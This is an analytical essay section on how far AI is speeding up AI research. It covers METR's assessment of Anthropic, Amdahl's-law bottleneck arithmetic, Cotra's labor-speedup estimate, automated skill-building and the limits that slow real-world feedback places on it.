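METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted.

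The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up, but weaker evidence about how widely the benefits have spread, because narrow gains can raise an index as much as broad ones. Most of the tasks in this index have clear answers, so the index would look almost the same even if progress in judging research ideas hadn't sped up at all.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and each step has to wait for the one before. AI makes 80 of those hours go ten times faster, so they take 8 hours. The other 20 hours stay the same. The project now takes 28 hours, and 100/28 is about 3.6, so the whole project goes 3.6 times faster even though most of the work goes ten times faster. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

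speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes a share p of the work go s times faster, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If p is 80 percent, the limit is a fivefold speedup.

The unchanged work used to take 20 percent of the time and now takes 71 percent (20 of 28 hours). OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's effort and becoming the bottlenecks. The table shows what could ease these bottlenecks.

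| Change | Hours needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of work go 10 times faster | 8 + 20 = 28 | 3.6 |
| 80 hours go 100 times faster | 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 80 hours go 10 times faster, the other 20 go twice as fast | 8 + 10 = 18 | 5.6 |
| 80 hours go 10 times faster, the other 20 go 5 times faster | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8.3 |
| 80 hours go 10 times faster, and 30 hours of AI-suited work replace 10 of the other 20 | 8 + 3 + 10 = 21 | 4.8 |
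| 80 hours go 10 times faster, and people do the other 20 at the same time | 20 | 5.0 |

Doing the neglected 20 hours of work twice as fast helps more than making AI another ten times faster at what it already does well. So the pace of research depends heavily on whether AI's skills improve together. On the unitary view, whatever makes AI faster at coding also speeds up the remaining work, which eases the bottleneck without a separate effort. On the bundle view, research could stay near five times its old speed until somebody builds the missing skills.

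The replacement in the fifth row compensates for a missing skill. An experienced researcher might spend ten hours deciding which of several ideas is most promising. Agents that lack this judgment could try all of the ideas instead, which might take a human 30 hours but the agents only three. Trying everything uses more computing power, and whether developers will have enough is the subject of a large, separate debate.

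The same arithmetic explains why large gains in coding can have modest effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as many lines of code a day as they used to, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. If writing code had been half of their work and really did become eight times faster, their work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times faster.

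Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's overall result to the speedup in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Since researchers' labor is only one of the things that progress depends on, she argues, labor must have sped up by much more than progress has:

1. If AI doubled the rate at which models improve, the discovery of better algorithms must have sped up by more than that. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
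2. In a simple economic model that gives equal weight to labor and experiments, the speedup in labor is the square of this number, or four to nine times.
3. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so today's figure may be nearer ten.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original work stays at its old speed, even if the rest takes no time. If Cotra is right, AI must already have sped up or replaced nearly everything that Anthropic's researchers used to do, including much that looks like judgment.

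The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra acknowledges. Squaring magnifies any error, so a factor of 1.4 becomes 2 and a factor of 3 becomes 9. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold, but people often judge this poorly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even for a fourfold speedup, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judged such a speedup very unlikely when Anthropic suggested it earlier in 2026. METR's assessment makes it more plausible now, though the public evidence falls well short of establishing it.

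### Building the missing skills automatically

A position between the two views is that even if every skill needs its own training, AI might be able to provide it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post, argues that good generalists might be much harder to build than people assume. A commenter replied that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which wouldn't be generally intelligent itself but could produce specialized modules for one field after another.

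For a language model, producing a new skill would go roughly like this:

1. Find something useful that the model does badly.
2. Write thousands of practice tasks for it.
3. Write the software for a training environment where the model can attempt the tasks.
4. Write a program, or train another model, to mark the attempts.
5. Run the reinforcement learning and fix whatever breaks.
6. Test the model on new tasks, and check that it hasn't forgotten its other skills.

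All six steps are also part of AI research. A system that learned to do them well could use them to improve its own weak points, including any step it still did badly. It could then learn medicine and law even if none of its programming skill transferred to them, which is one way to avoid Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

The LessWrong post uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter. It scores three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, from 0 to 100, and multiplies the scores to measure an AI system's power. Suppose that a balanced system with scores of 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as a specialist with 100, 5 and 5. The balanced system has a power of 1,000 and the specialist 2,500, so developers would build the specialist. If the specialist could then raise its two weak scores from 5 to 10, its power would quadruple to 10,000. The post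 uses the example to argue that a narrow system could be the most dangerous kind. The example also shows that a specialist that is good at building skills would gain most from working on its weaknesses.

Agents already do parts of the six steps well. They write a lot of code, which is most of step 3, and OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, which is part of step 5. The difficulty is in steps 2 and 4. To write good practice tasks in tax law, a system has to know what good tax advice looks like, and a system that knew this might not need much practice. The LessWrong post makes a similar objection, that a general ability to program specialists might require a general understanding of problems.

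An evaluation is nearly the same thing as a training environment, since both consist of tasks and a way of marking them. So if METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, AI is probably not yet good at designing practice for unfamiliar skills either. But METR's researchers need tests that measure the strongest models accurately, whereas a flawed practice task can still teach a model something. Models might also do much better if people told them which skill to test and what good work in it looks like.

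Another commenter on the post suggested that a system could be excellent at making specialists but terrible at choosing which ones to make. OpenAI's current division of labor is a bit like this, because agents do much of the building while people decide what to build.

Step 6 gets more expensive as skills get more advanced. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. This expense would make it harder to know how good a skill was, but it wouldn't stop developers from building the skill, because they can train a model without knowing how long people take.

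A direct test of automated skill-building would start with a field in which a model does badly. The model would carry out all six steps without help, and independent experts would measure its improvement. Repeating this in ten fields would show whether the recipe works across fields or only in those that resemble programming.

### Skills that need slow feedback

Some feedback comes from real-world results, which AI can't speed up. Suppose building any new skill takes 10 months of work, plus a wait for results, and the wait varies by field. Each new generation of AI halves the work but can't shorten the wait.

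| Wait for results | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.0 |
| 2 months | 12 months | 7 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.7 |
| 24 months | 34 months | 29 | 26.5 | 25.25 | 1.3 |

Waiting for results limits the overall speedup, just as human work does. A system could extend its skills very quickly in fields where a computer can check its answers, but hardly speed up in fields where it has to wait years to find out whether it was right.

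Waiting is less of an obstacle than human labor in one respect, because many waits can overlap. If the system started learning fifty skills together, and each needed two years of results, it could learn them all in a little over two years. But most learning takes several rounds of trying something, seeing the result and trying something better. Ten rounds with a year's wait in each take ten years, however many copies of the system are working.

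AI might avoid some of the waiting by practicing on past cases. Thousands of business plans and medical trials have known outcomes, and a model could try to predict them and be graded immediately. But these records cover only what people have tried, so a model could learn little from them about a treatment or strategy that nobody has used. Experts could also grade a model's work before the results come in, but the model would then learn what experts approve of, which may differ from what succeeds. Grading by AI would be faster still, but in METR's test with philosophical arguments, models were worse graders than people.

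Feedback in AI research is sometimes slow. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, whose value may take a long time to become clear. But developers can often try an idea on a small model in a day before they spend months on a large one, which gives an AI system many more chances to learn from its choices than a doctor gets from patients. Some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, but good judgment about AI research is still probably easier to train than good judgment about medicine or business.

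AI systems might therefore become good at choosing research directions well before they become comparably good at decisions in fields where results take longer. If that skill carried over to choosing treatments or business strategies, the long waits would matter much less, because a system would start in each new field with good judgment and need fewer rounds of feedback to improve. If it didn't carry over, even a system that had fully automated AI research would have to wait for results in each slower field.
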